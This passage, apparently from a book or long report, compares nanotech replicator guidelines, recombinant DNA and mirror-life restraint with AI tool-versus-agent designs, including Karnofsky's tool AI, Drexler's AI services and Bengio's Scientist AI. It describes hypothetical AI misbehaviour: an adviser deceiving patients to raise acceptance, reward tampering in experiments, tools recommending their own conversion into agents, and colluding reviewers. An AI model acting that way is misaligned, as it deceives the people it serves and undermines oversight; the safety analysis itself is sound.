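Version 6, in April 2006, kept the rule for manufacturing but allowed for replicators elsewhere. Jacobstein thought that non-autonomous replicating systems might have controlled uses in medicine, environmental monitoring and specialized security work. He defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to copy itself and the instructions for doing so. The 2004 version had defined any self-replicating machine in almost the same words. Under the 2006 definition, a device that could copy itself but received its instructions by broadcast would count as non-autonomous.

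That distinction is weak if it depends only on the missing instructions. Jacobstein accepted that a sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, turn such systems into replicators able to spread in nature, so he wanted several independent safeguards in each design.

The exceptions are not equally persuasive. Freitas and Merkle argued that medical devices should never replicate inside the body. A factory can make them, a doctor can inject them, and they will be smaller and simpler without copying machinery. The same reasoning applies to most monitoring devices.

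The case for using replicators in defence is harder to dismiss, because if someone released a free-living replicator, the defenders might need to multiply their own machines just as fast and in the same places. Jacobstein suggested that replicating devices might be needed to respond quickly to an attack. Kurzweil went further and argued that any immune system against hostile replicators would have to include self-replicating nanotechnology. Jacobstein conceded Joy's point that such a system could attack what it was meant to protect, but he did not think this made it useless. The drafters were thus prepared to give up replicators where a factory did the job better, but were less willing to do so where an enemy might have them.

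### The studies Congress ordered

The Guidelines also had some influence in Washington. Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, testified to the House Science Committee in April 2003. According to Freitas and Merkle, the wording of the Guidelines went into an amendment to the nanotechnology bill then before the House. The bill before Congress that May called for two studies. One would determine whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, when it might arrive on a commercial scale, and what research it would need. The other would consider what standards or guidelines safe nanotechnology required, including rules for self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

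The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) kept the safety study, under the heading of "responsible development", and the study's listed subjects still include self-replicating machines and their release. The final law dropped one item from the House's list, the distribution of the means to develop molecular manufacturing. People who followed the bill have sometimes misreported this outcome. Freitas and Merkle, for example, wrote that the law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

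The most serious loss was the feasibility study, which the act replaced with a study of molecular self-assembly, in which some molecules arrange themselves into ordered structures without a machine to place them. Chemists already used self-assembly every day, so its feasibility was in little doubt. The industry newsletter *TNT Weekly* (2003) first took the change for a politician's mistake. A week later it reported that the change was apparently deliberate, and that the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that played a large part in producing the bill, had confirmed that molecular nanotechnology was excluded. The newsletter called the outcome a farce because Congress would take seriously the release of self-replicating nanobots but would not ask whether anyone could build basic molecular machinery.

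The two studies were part of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee held a workshop on responsible development in March 2005, but its analysis focused on health and environmental research into existing materials, such as experiments in which carbon nanotubes had harmed the lungs of mice and rats. This focus was sensible because workers were already handling nanotubes.

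The National Research Council committee went beyond what Congress had asked about feasibility. It quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices, then considered whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It found a "gulf" between what researchers could foresee and the popular picture of machines cheaply making computers or buildings from the bottom up.

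### A rule without a temptation

As of December 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory, or even a single general-purpose fabricator that could make another. Joy expected the assembler breakthrough within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

The closest work in 2006 involved scanning probes, extremely fine tips that can move or remove individual atoms. Researchers had placed metal atoms on smooth metal surfaces, but the structures held together only at very low temperatures. In another technique, researchers covered a silicon wafer with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones with a current from the tip. In 2004 a group used it to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow and very difficult. The committee estimated that if the smallest features in chip manufacturing kept halving every five years, industry would work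 at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. Even that technology would only pattern surfaces and could not assemble products or copy itself.

Biological methods have supplied other useful parts. Drexler noted in 2006 that researchers could design DNA strands that folded into structures of a million atoms, and could make them in a working day. He thought engineers might one day use these structures as frameworks for building molecular machines. This is a possible route to a nanofactory, but no one has built one this way.

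No company can build a replicator, so none has had to turn down the profits from one, and the Guidelines have never been tested in the situation they were written for. James Lewis (2009), who maintained Foresight's website, pointed this out. He contrasted self-replicating nanotechnology with genetic engineering in 1975, when researchers had a working technique and wanted to start using it. In nanotechnology, the lack of rules about escaped replicators was not holding up any of the basic work of the decade or so after he wrote.

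Lewis also quoted the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who criticized the Guidelines for devoting nearly half of their rules to self-replication while seeming to regard it as unnecessary and uneconomic. She preferred an international body with exclusive rights to produce self-replicators. A safety document may properly spend most of its length on an unlikely disaster. But if the Guidelines were right about the economics, their main rule forbade something that few people would have wanted to do.

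The absence of replicators also has a less flattering explanation. By Drexler's account, molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. Scientists working on particles and coatings had found that the word "nanotechnology" attracted interest and money. But they could not deliver what the public expected from it, and they did not want people to think they were about to release swarms of ravenous machines. They blamed Drexler for both problems. They found it convenient to dismiss the whole idea as nonsense, and those who controlled the funding came to accept this view. Drexler wrote that the organizers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government's research programme, were careful not to invite any speaker or fund anything that might suggest the idea deserved consideration.

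The best-known critic, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, argued in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Drexler thought that Smalley had refuted only the popular version of the idea, and that young researchers felt freer to discuss ambitious aims after the exchange. Drexler also considered the 2006 review a turning point because it called for experiments.

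Drexler is an interested party, and his version barely allows for the possibility that many chemists found his proposals unconvincing. Lewis, who was sympathetic to them, acknowledged that mainstream scientists were still largely sceptical in 2009. But the change to the 2003 act fits the claim that some people in the field wanted the subject kept off the agenda. On either explanation, caution about replicators was not why the government declined to fund the technology that might have led to them.

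This leaves premise 3 with very little support. There is no reason to doubt that the people at Monterey meant the choice they made, but they were choosing between designs on paper, they already believed the dangerous one was inferior, and hardly anyone was funding either. Their conduct is a poor guide to what an AI company will do when it decides whether to release a profitable agent.

### Recombinant DNA after 1975

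The precedent the Monterey group had in mind is more informative, because it involved real organisms and required people to give up real work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning an experiment with a tumour virus and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that such work might create an infectious form of cancer, and Berg agreed to postpone the experiment.

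In 1974 Berg and others published a letter calling for a moratorium on the experiments that seemed most likely to produce dangerous bacteria or viruses. Reynolds reports that scientists generally observed the moratorium until they met at Asilomar in 1975 to work out detailed rules. Those rules became the basis of the guidelines that the NIH issued in 1976 for the research it funded.

The rules combined physical containment, such as sealed rooms, with biological containment, which meant using organisms designed not to survive outside the laboratory if they escaped. The geneticist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* and named it χ1776, after the American bicentennial. Bile killed it, and it could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the laboratory had to supply. The artificial "vitamins" in *Engines of Creation* and the Foresight Guidelines work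 on the same principle.

Unlike the choice of a nanofactory, this redesign had a noticeable drawback. χ1776 was awkward to grow, so researchers in a hurry had reason to prefer a sturdier strain. Competition soon tested the rules. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene, had used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

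The rules stayed in place after this, but the NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the usual laboratory strains of *E. coli* survived poorly in people. Eventually most researchers could go back to using those strains. Companies without NIH money continued to submit projects for review although they did not have to, but by then complying was much less of a burden.

Reynolds counts the episode as a success, and it was one in that a large industry grew up without the feared epidemics. It is harder to say how much the containment achieved, since most of the feared dangers turned out not to exist. The case does show that scientists with a working technique will accept delay and inconvenience for safety, at least for a few years and while they believe in the danger. They were also under pressure from a funding agency that could withhold money. The case doesn't show whether they would have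 kept a burdensome restriction permanently, because the evidence let them drop it.

### Mirror life

A newer case is closer to the nanofactory argument. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and in principle somebody could build a whole bacterium out of them.

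In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in it. It might survive in nature on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, and then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. A free-living nanotechnological replicator would pose a similar danger, but biologists have better reason to think a mirror bacterium is possible. The group estimated that one was at least a decade away.

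Adamala and some of her co-authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves, so they were giving up their own research when they recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. They also recommended that funders refuse to support the attempt, and they declined to rely on the kind of safeguard used for recombinant DNA. They thought a mirror bacterium that needed an artificial nutrient would still be too dangerous, because the safeguard could fail or someone could remove it.

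They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules. These could be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, and a mirror protein cannot copy itself. As with the nanofactory, the proposal was to keep the products without making an organism that could multiply on its own.

It is hard to decide how far researchers should be allowed to go from mirror molecules toward a mirror cell. By 2025 much of the argument was about the mirror ribosome. Chemists have to build mirror proteins step by step, which is slow and becomes impractical for very long ones. A mirror ribosome could make them far more easily, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to obtain. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China used a mirror enzyme to make mirror versions of the RNA that makes up most of a ribosome. Some researchers wanted to stop before anyone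 completed a working mirror ribosome. Others replied that a ribosome would still be a long way from a living cell, and that stopping before then would lose much of the research's medical value.

Biologists could agree fairly easily to give up the mirror cell, since few of the foreseeable benefits depended on it. The ribosome is a better test of premise 3, because leaving it out would mean losing something they want.

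## What separates a tool from an agent

Biologists who give up the mirror cell know what they are leaving out. Premise 4 requires AI developers to know what they would be leaving out if they gave up open-ended autonomy. According to one influential proposal, they would leave out only the program's last step, in which it carries out a plan instead of showing the plan to somebody.

### Karnofsky's two programs

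Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this proposal while reviewing the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worked on giving it safe goals. An early version appears in his long exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He developed it in a 2012 critique of the institute, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique in full.

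His example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting and ask again. The score doesn't depend on whether the driver accepts the route, so tricking the driver wouldn't improve it.

Karnofsky imagined software that would do the same for almost any problem. Let A be the set of possible actions and D the data the program holds. For each action a, the program predicts an outcome f(a, D) and gives it a score U according to the user's goal. It then picks the action with the highest score:

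a* = the a in A that maximizes U(f(a, D))

A tool and an agent both compute the action a*. The tool reports it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent executes it. Karnofsky thought programmers could switch most software from one mode to the other. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

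The program also works from a fixed set of data and does not gather more before it reports. If more data would help, it reports what to collect and why. Karnofsky allowed a few harmless actions, such as querying an online service, and expected people to permit more as they learned from experience which reviews they could safely skip.

He claimed only that such a tool would have no aims of its own. He told Tallinn that it would still be enormously dangerous, because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted.

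### Oracles and services

Tallinn brought up a classification from a book that Nick Bostrom was then writing. An oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky at first called his design a form of oracle, but by 2012 he distinguished the two. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent locked in a box or carefully designed to want to answer helpfully, while his tool had no desires and needed no box.

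"Oracle" therefore describes a system's output, while "tool" also describes its internal workings. Two systems could give identical answers for years even if only one of them chose its answers to achieve some outcome.

Unlike a tool, an AI service in Drexler's sense can act. Drexler defines a service by its task and leaves open how engineers implement it. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents depends on who acts, while Drexler's depends on how far the task extends. In a self-driving car, for example, one component provides steering to the rest. Nobody approves each turn of the wheel, so the steering system is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. It is also a service, because its task and resources are limited.

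### Dimensions of autonomy

Karnofsky's switch has two positions, but engineers have long used finer scales for automated machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, traces these scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts a more recent scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role that remains for the user.

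| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and leads the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long periods, asking the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only for permission in specified risky situations |
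| 5 | Observer | Acts with full autonomy while the user can only monitor it |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports that the user opens. At level 3, it surveys the literature itself and asks the user which areas to explore further. The model, its tools and the computer are the same at each level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. This supports premise 4 with respect to permission to act.

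Some scales, however, combine permission with other dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a scale that runs from a system that can perform a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. A system can move up this scale by becoming more versatile or by working with less oversight.

At least three other things can vary independently of permission: the length of the task, the breadth of the goal, and access to resources such as tools, money and computing power. A ship's autopilot may run for weeks, while a trading program may finish in milliseconds. Holding a compass heading is a far narrower goal than making money. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy in their sense but can do very little.

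LawZero, the research organization of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are the ways a system can affect the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, argues that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes. A chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, but it can only move pieces. A language model that has learned only to model human text has no goal in this sense, though developers typically give it one by training it further to follow instructions and earn human approval. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would restrict affordances and goals but not intelligence.

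Reporting a plan instead of executing it clearly restricts affordances. Karnofsky's critics doubt that it does anything about goals.

### Whether the search is the dangerous part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had already argued that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, he said it would need them "in order to decide how to think", because it would have to choose what to learn and which of countless possible answers to examine. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software searches well and still runs as a tool.

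*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* attributes the problem to the difficulty of searching for a plan, whether or not an AI system carries the plan out. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI for the fastest way to end an epidemic, and the AI scores plans only by the number of infections. The highest-scoring plan may do terrible harm that the score leaves out, and an AI that only prints plans would choose the same plan as one that executes them.

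Karnofsky replied to Tallinn that the user can inspect the predicted results, add a constraint and run the program again, as a driver does to avoid a particular road. This is an advantage over an agent that acts at once, but it works only if the predicted results show the harm and the user can recognize it. A driver can spot a bad route in seconds, but few people could judge whether ten thousand steps of unfamiliar chemistry were safe.

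Tallinn also asked whether the program might seize more hardware to answer an extremely hard mathematical question. Karnofsky replied that it would use only the hardware and data it already had. That reply is sound if something outside the program enforces that limit, in which case a question that is too hard goes unanswered.

A deeper version of Yudkowsky's objection concerns the planner. In 2021, he and Richard Ngo discussed whether an AI system could understand the world better than people do while being much less of an agent. Ngo thought it could. A system trained mainly to make predictions might lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, and one trained to prove theorems might far surpass mathematicians without caring about anything outside mathematics. People seek power partly because they evolved in conditions that rewarded it, and AI systems need not have that history.

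Yudkowsky replied that the abilities overlap more than they appear to. Training a system to drive red cars well also makes it able to drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same skills. In his view, proving theorems draws on the kind of reasoning that people also use to make tools and manipulate one another. He allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast number of memorized patterns with a deep search.

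AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This does not settle the argument, because the strongest systems are general models that also work as agents, and nobody has isolated their mathematical ability from their other abilities.

The car analogy is convincing about ability but much less so about motive, since a driver who can handle a blue car may not want to drive one. Yudkowsky himself allowed that one could perhaps build a system that can drive red cars but refuses to drive blue ones. If he is right that the abilities overlap, developers cannot make a powerful planner safe by leaving out the knowledge of how to do harm. A fabricator in a nanofactory has no machinery for digesting a forest, but a system that can plan a vaccination campaign already has most of what it needs to plan something harmful.

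Karnofsky's belief that planning could be cleanly separated from acting also depended on how people would build AI. He expected programmers to figure out how human prediction works and implement it on faster hardware, and he found it hard to imagine general intelligence emerging from trial and error. He accepted that some approaches, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Developers later trained large neural networks, which are closer to a black box than to the program Karnofsky expected, and a trained network has no line of code that separates choosing a plan from describing it.

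A cleaner division is between the model, which produces text, and the scaffold, which turns some of that text into actions. Removing the scaffold removes the means of acting, but any aims the model acquired in training remain and may affect what it writes.

### A plan to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, accepted the separation between tools and agents and asked what an excellent tool would recommend. The user wants the best plan that the available resources allow. These include money, energy, influence and the AI system itself, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the system into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the system gets smarter.

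This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be complicated and have this effect along the way, or involve copying the software into another program. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends, which Armstrong considered an indirect way of making it an agent.

One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default, and that if somebody tells it to make a million paperclips and stop, creating an agent that never stops would violate the instruction. Another participant answered that a program can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan creates an agent. Much therefore depends on whether "stop" applies only to the program or also to the consequences of its advice, because limiting how long the program runs doesn't limit those consequences.

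Another reply is that Karnofsky's design fixes the set of actions, A, in advance, so a programmer could leave out every action that modifies, copies or connects the AI system. This would be easy for a route planner, which only chooses among roads. It would be much harder for a general planner, which has to build new actions from simpler ones. A step such as "hire a contractor to automate this" could reintroduce an agent without describing it as one.

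"Want" is also too strong a word for what Armstrong described. A program can rank a plan first without trying to carry it out, and a person who reads "make me an agent" can refuse. Armstrong thought a tool might conceal such a plan, but only if its programmed preferences gave it a reason to. Without concealment, his argument is mainly that people would be tempted to follow the plan, because an honest adviser would often tell them, correctly, that an agent would serve them better.

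### Trust and persuasion

A person has to examine advice to know when to refuse it. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy. Over-reliance could develop without any change to the software, because after a thousand good recommendations, checking the next one seems like a waste of time. A person who stops checking simply carries out the software's decisions. Karnofsky's plan to drop reviews that had proved unnecessary would similarly remove checks, but on purpose. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

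Drexler is more confident about the decisions that matter most. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence, but to keep strategic ones, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He adds that a leader short of time could scan the options and choose quickly by instinct. The leader would still have the authority to decide, but would hardly be checking the system's suggestions.

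An adviser might also try to get its advice accepted. Suppose a medical system can recommend treatment A, worth 100 to the patient after allowing for side effects, or treatment B, worth 60. Given honest descriptions, patients accept A 40% of the time and B 90% of the time, and those who refuse get nothing. If developers optimize the system for results, it scores each recommendation by multiplying the treatment's value by the chance of acceptance. Honest advice then scores 40 for A and 54 for B. But if playing down A's side effects raises acceptance to 95%, the score for A rises to 95, and the system does best by deceiving patients.

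Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it. A then scores 100 and B scores 60, however the system describes them. An adviser optimized for results chooses a recommendation a and a message m to maximize p(a, m) × V(a), where p is the chance that the client accepts the recommendation and V is its value if accepted. Drexler's adviser maximizes V(a) alone. The message doesn't affect this score, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. He would also have the adviser present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, since people's preferences may not fit a single score.

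One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's objection noted that the prediction step in his account could estimate either what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program output that action. Only the second estimate includes the output's effect on the people who read it. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has to use the first.

The mathematics is simple, but a system that follows it may be hard to build. If developers train an adviser on customers' ratings, they reward pleasing answers, whatever formula they had in mind. Scientist AI's training method is meant to prevent this by withholding feedback about the later effects of its answers, which *AI Safety* (2026) describes as removing the incentive to manipulate people. Drexler warns that competition will often favour advisers that people find appealing over those that serve them well. He also notes that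 his scoring rule doesn't make a harmful plan safe. Safety still depends on how well the system assesses its options, which was Yudkowsky's concern about the search.

### Four hard cases

A route planner remains a tool by design even if its users obey every instruction, but in practice it then determines where their cars go. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, but companies now sell cars that drive themselves. Blind obedience to a route planner matters fairly little because the planner can only name roads and each task ends at the destination, so the worst likely result is a bad route. It would matter more if the developer rewarded the planner for the share of drivers who obeyed it.

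A chatbot also only produces text when it writes a program that somebody runs without reading, and it has low autonomy under Feng and colleagues' definition because it is designed to work with a user. But the program can do whatever the user's account allows, such as deleting files, sending messages or calling the chatbot again in a loop. By running it, the user does the job of a scaffold. Blind trust is more dangerous here than with the route planner because the chatbot's output can be almost anything. Running the program on an isolated computer would limit what it could affect even if nobody read the code.

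Karnofsky's test doesn't clearly classify a video recommender as a tool or an agent. The recommender resembles Google Maps more than an agent in that it scores the available videos and displays the best ones. But if the score is predicted viewing time, it maximizes the viewer's reaction to the display, so reporting and executing are the same step. Drexler's distinction works better, because such a system is optimized to get its suggestions accepted. Its time horizon also matters. Changing a person's tastes would do little to improve the results of a system that predicts only the next click, but it might greatly improve those of a system that maximizes viewing over a year.

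In the last case, a company runs on a chain of narrow services that forecast demand, set prices, order stock, buy advertising, and move money to whichever activities earned the most last month. Every task has a limit and ends on time. Together the services pursue profit indefinitely, acquire resources and respond to threats, although no single service has any of those goals. Drexler acknowledges that coupled services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour.

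An autonomy scale could miss this. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system. Each service in the chain could wait for approval from the next and so receive a low autonomy rating, even if no person had approved anything for a year.

### What developers can leave out

Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". The same is true of replicators, yet engineers can still design a fabricator that is far from able to survive in the wild. AI developers can likewise aim for a wide margin between a system and an agent, even without a sharp boundary. They would have to describe that margin for the whole arrangement, including the system's users and any connected programs, because each component of the chatbot and the company looks harmless on its own.

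One way to find the margin is to suppose that people approve everything. The route planner still stops at the destination, code on an isolated computer still cannot reach the internet, and an adviser scored in Drexler's way still gains nothing by deceiving its client. These limits are part of the design. But the general planner that Karnofsky hoped for would lose much of its protection, which depends on a person reading its reports and sometimes saying no. Making the planner report instead of execute is therefore closer to adding a guard than to leaving out machinery, as the nanofactory does.

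Premise 4 holds in a weaker form. Developers can limit what a system has access to, end its task at a fixed point and avoid rewarding it for people's reactions. They probably cannot remove the ability to plan harmful things from a system that plans well in general, so the safety margin has to come from its goals and its access. Its access is easy to inspect in a list of tools and permissions, but its goals are much harder to check because they depend on what training has done to the model.

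## Two designs for capable AI without open-ended goals

Drexler and Bengio have each proposed a way to build very capable AI without open-ended goals. Drexler would give every system a task so limited that gathering power would not help with it. Bengio would train a system to predict the world without preferring any outcome, so it would have no goals. Premise 4 requires only one design to work.

Drexler set out Comprehensive AI Services in a 2019 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Bengio and his co-authors described Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero has since worked out parts of it in more detail.

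### Intelligence without a single mind

Drexler thinks people imagine advanced AI as a mind because minds are the only intelligence they know. An animal has to survive, and it learns and acts over one lifetime in one body, but AI developers don't have to copy that arrangement. Developers can train a system on one set of computers, stop its learning, and run ten thousand copies that keep no memory from one job to the next.

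Generality then comes from the collection of services. If no existing service can do a job, other services can develop one that does. A collection that kept extending itself would eventually cover almost any task, so Drexler counts it as generally intelligent even if no single system in it is. Some of its products would be agents, which people could order for particular jobs such as driving a truck, but progress in the technology would not depend on agents.

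AI research is one of the jobs that services would do. One system might suggest a change to a training method, a second write the code, a third produce training data and a fourth test the result. The resulting system may replace one of the four in the next round, but none of them has rewritten itself. Drexler thinks this process is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, because any technique that would let an agent improve itself would be useful to developers earlier, as a tool for improving AI in general.

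Such a loop could run too fast for people to approve every step. Drexler thinks they could monitor it from outside and concentrate on its outputs, because a better training algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody applies it. This is reasonable for work on algorithms, but less so for research services that write and run code on real computers, because their experiments can affect the world directly.

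An AI system can have broad knowledge even if its task is limited. Drexler's example is translation. Translating a medical article well requires some knowledge of medicine, and translating a spy novel requires knowledge of how people deceive one another. More knowledge keeps improving the translation. A translation system could therefore have more knowledge of the world than any person and still only translate text.

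This is a good answer to the idea that broad knowledge brings broad ambitions, but translation is an easy case because the original text determines nearly everything about the output and the system hardly has to plan. Designing a drug means searching through possibilities that nobody has written down, which is the kind of work that worried Yudkowsky. For that work, Drexler relies on the limits of the task.

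### Why a bounded task gives little reason to seek power

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve any goal. People usually cite it as a warning, since it means a very intelligent system need not have decent goals. Drexler points out that "any goal" includes small goals with a deadline, and that instrumental convergence has little force for those, because effort spent gaining power is wasted if the task ends before the power can be used.

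Suppose an engineering firm gives a design system one hour to find the lightest bracket that will hold a certain weight. Taking over a data centre might lead to lighter brackets next year, but they would add nothing to a score that closes after an hour. Drexler would also charge the system for the resources it uses and for effects outside its task:

score = quality of the result − cost of resources − cost of side effects

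If using 50 more computer-hours would add 10 points for a better bracket but subtract 50 for the computing time, the best plan does not use them. A stronger optimizer finds that plan more reliably. Drexler therefore argues that strong optimization can constrain a system, whereas many writers expect it to make a system more dangerous.

The formula is hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a side effect and how heavily to penalize it, which brings back some of the difficulty of stating a safe goal. A deadline also doesn't stop a system from taking extra computers before the deadline if they would help and the penalty is too low.

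A more basic problem is that a trained system may not acquire the bounded goal its developers specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this with training a bear. A cub will do tricks for fish, but a grown grizzly may realize it can take the fish. A system rewarded for good work on one-hour tasks might likewise come to pursue the reward itself, which is a goal with no time limit.

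Drexler thinks this comparison misdescribes the technology. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the "reward" is a number that the training program uses to adjust the system. The system does not receive this number as a bear receives a fish, and nothing in the mathematics makes it want more. Drexler is right about the mechanism, but training could still produce a system that acts to get high scores. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites experiments in which leading models tampered with their rewards in weak ways, in situations researchers had set up to make this possible. Drexler also says that systems built with reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous.

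### Curing cancer one task at a time

A common worry is that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might run lethal experiments on people to speed up the research, or stop anyone from switching it off before it had finished. In McCluskey's version of the example, curing cancer remains the goal of the people in charge, not of any AI system.

Suppose a research hospital wants a drug for one type of pancreatic cancer. Its staff might divide up the work like this:

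| Task for an AI service | What it delivers | Limits | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness in the tumour | A ranked list of proteins the tumour needs, with the evidence | One day; can read research papers and patient records but change nothing | Biologists follow up the evidence, and a second system looks for studies that contradict it |
| Design molecules | 200 candidates that should block one protein | A fixed amount of computing | Chemists make some of them and measure how well they bind |
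| Predict side effects | A risk estimate for each candidate | No contact with the laboratory | Tests on cells, and predictions for old drugs whose effects are known |
| Run laboratory tests | Measurements for the best 20 | A list of permitted chemicals and amounts | Staff approve the procedure and repeat a sample of the tests |
| Plan a clinical trial | A written proposal | No contact with patients | An ethics committee and the drug regulator review it |

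None of these systems gets a higher score when fewer people die of cancer. The second system's score depends on how well its molecules bind, so tampering with the trial or hiding a side effect would not raise it. The staff also don't have to write down in advance everything that matters in a human life. If a drug turns out to cause infertility, they can decide then whether patients would accept it. Drexler regards such oversight as a source of value in design work rather than an obstacle.

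Some of the checks are better than others. A laboratory can measure binding within days, but a harmful effect that takes ten years to appear could get past every check in the table, as it can with drugs that people design.

Somebody also has to divide up the work. If the staff give that job to an AI planner, it works with the whole aim in view, even though it produces only a list of tasks. Requests that could each look routine to the person approving them can also be dangerous in combination. One service might choose a virus to carry a gene into the tumour, another might alter the virus so that the immune system ignores it, and a third might make it spread better through tissue. The hospital would need someone to review the whole project, which is much harder than checking a list of molecules.

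Other AI systems could help with the review, with some proposing solutions and others competing to find flaws in them. Drexler thinks it would be easy to prevent these systems from colluding to hide one another's mistakes. They would have different knowledge and roles, and would keep no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not develop a habit of returning favours. Two copies of the same model would be a poor pair because they would tend to miss the same flaw even without colluding.

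### What language models changed

Drexler had expected developers to build many specialized systems. A month after his report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Within a few years, a single model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write software. In 2023 Drexler reviewed, section by section, how his report had held up.

He thought most of it still applied. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, so a general ability could support a focused role. Language models were also producing training data for other language models, as his account of automated research suggested. He found it encouraging that the models had learned so much about the world from text. In 2019 he had discussed giving agents that knowledge by training them in rich, humanlike environments, which now seemed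 less necessary.

Other changes worried him. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but he accepted that language models had significantly weakened this argument. He now thought general agents were easier to build than he had expected and likely to be developed, although he still saw no good reason to want them. A language model can also play almost any character, so someone can ask it to play one that wants to conquer the world.

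The specialized services in Drexler's 2019 report were rather like his limited assemblers of 1986, which had fixed programs. A language model instructed to translate is more like a general assembler programmed to make toothbrushes. Its task is narrow because of its instructions and training, and different instructions can make it broad again. This affects how far Drexler's design removes the danger.

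Drexler acknowledged in his 2019 report that services could still do harm. They could make dangerous agents easier to build, strengthen people with bad intentions, and supply seductive and addictive products.

The company in the previous section showed how narrow services might together behave like an agent. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light without wanting to. Services that attract users, money and computing power will spread while others disappear, so after many rounds of selection the survivors may be good at attracting resources even if nobody designed them for it. Drexler added in 2023 that AI can evolve quickly.

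In his report, Drexler says only that ways of avoiding this need further study. His argument about deadlines does not cover it, because the deadline applies to each task and the selection goes on between tasks. People could limit it by keeping decisions about money and computing power for themselves, but safety would then depend on their continuing to do so.

### Recasting text as evidence about who said what

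Bengio thinks that both steps developers use to train language models can produce goals nobody intended, and Scientist AI would use neither. Developers first train a model to continue text that people have written. People write to persuade, flatter and mislead, so the model learns to reproduce those patterns along with facts about the world. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to please.

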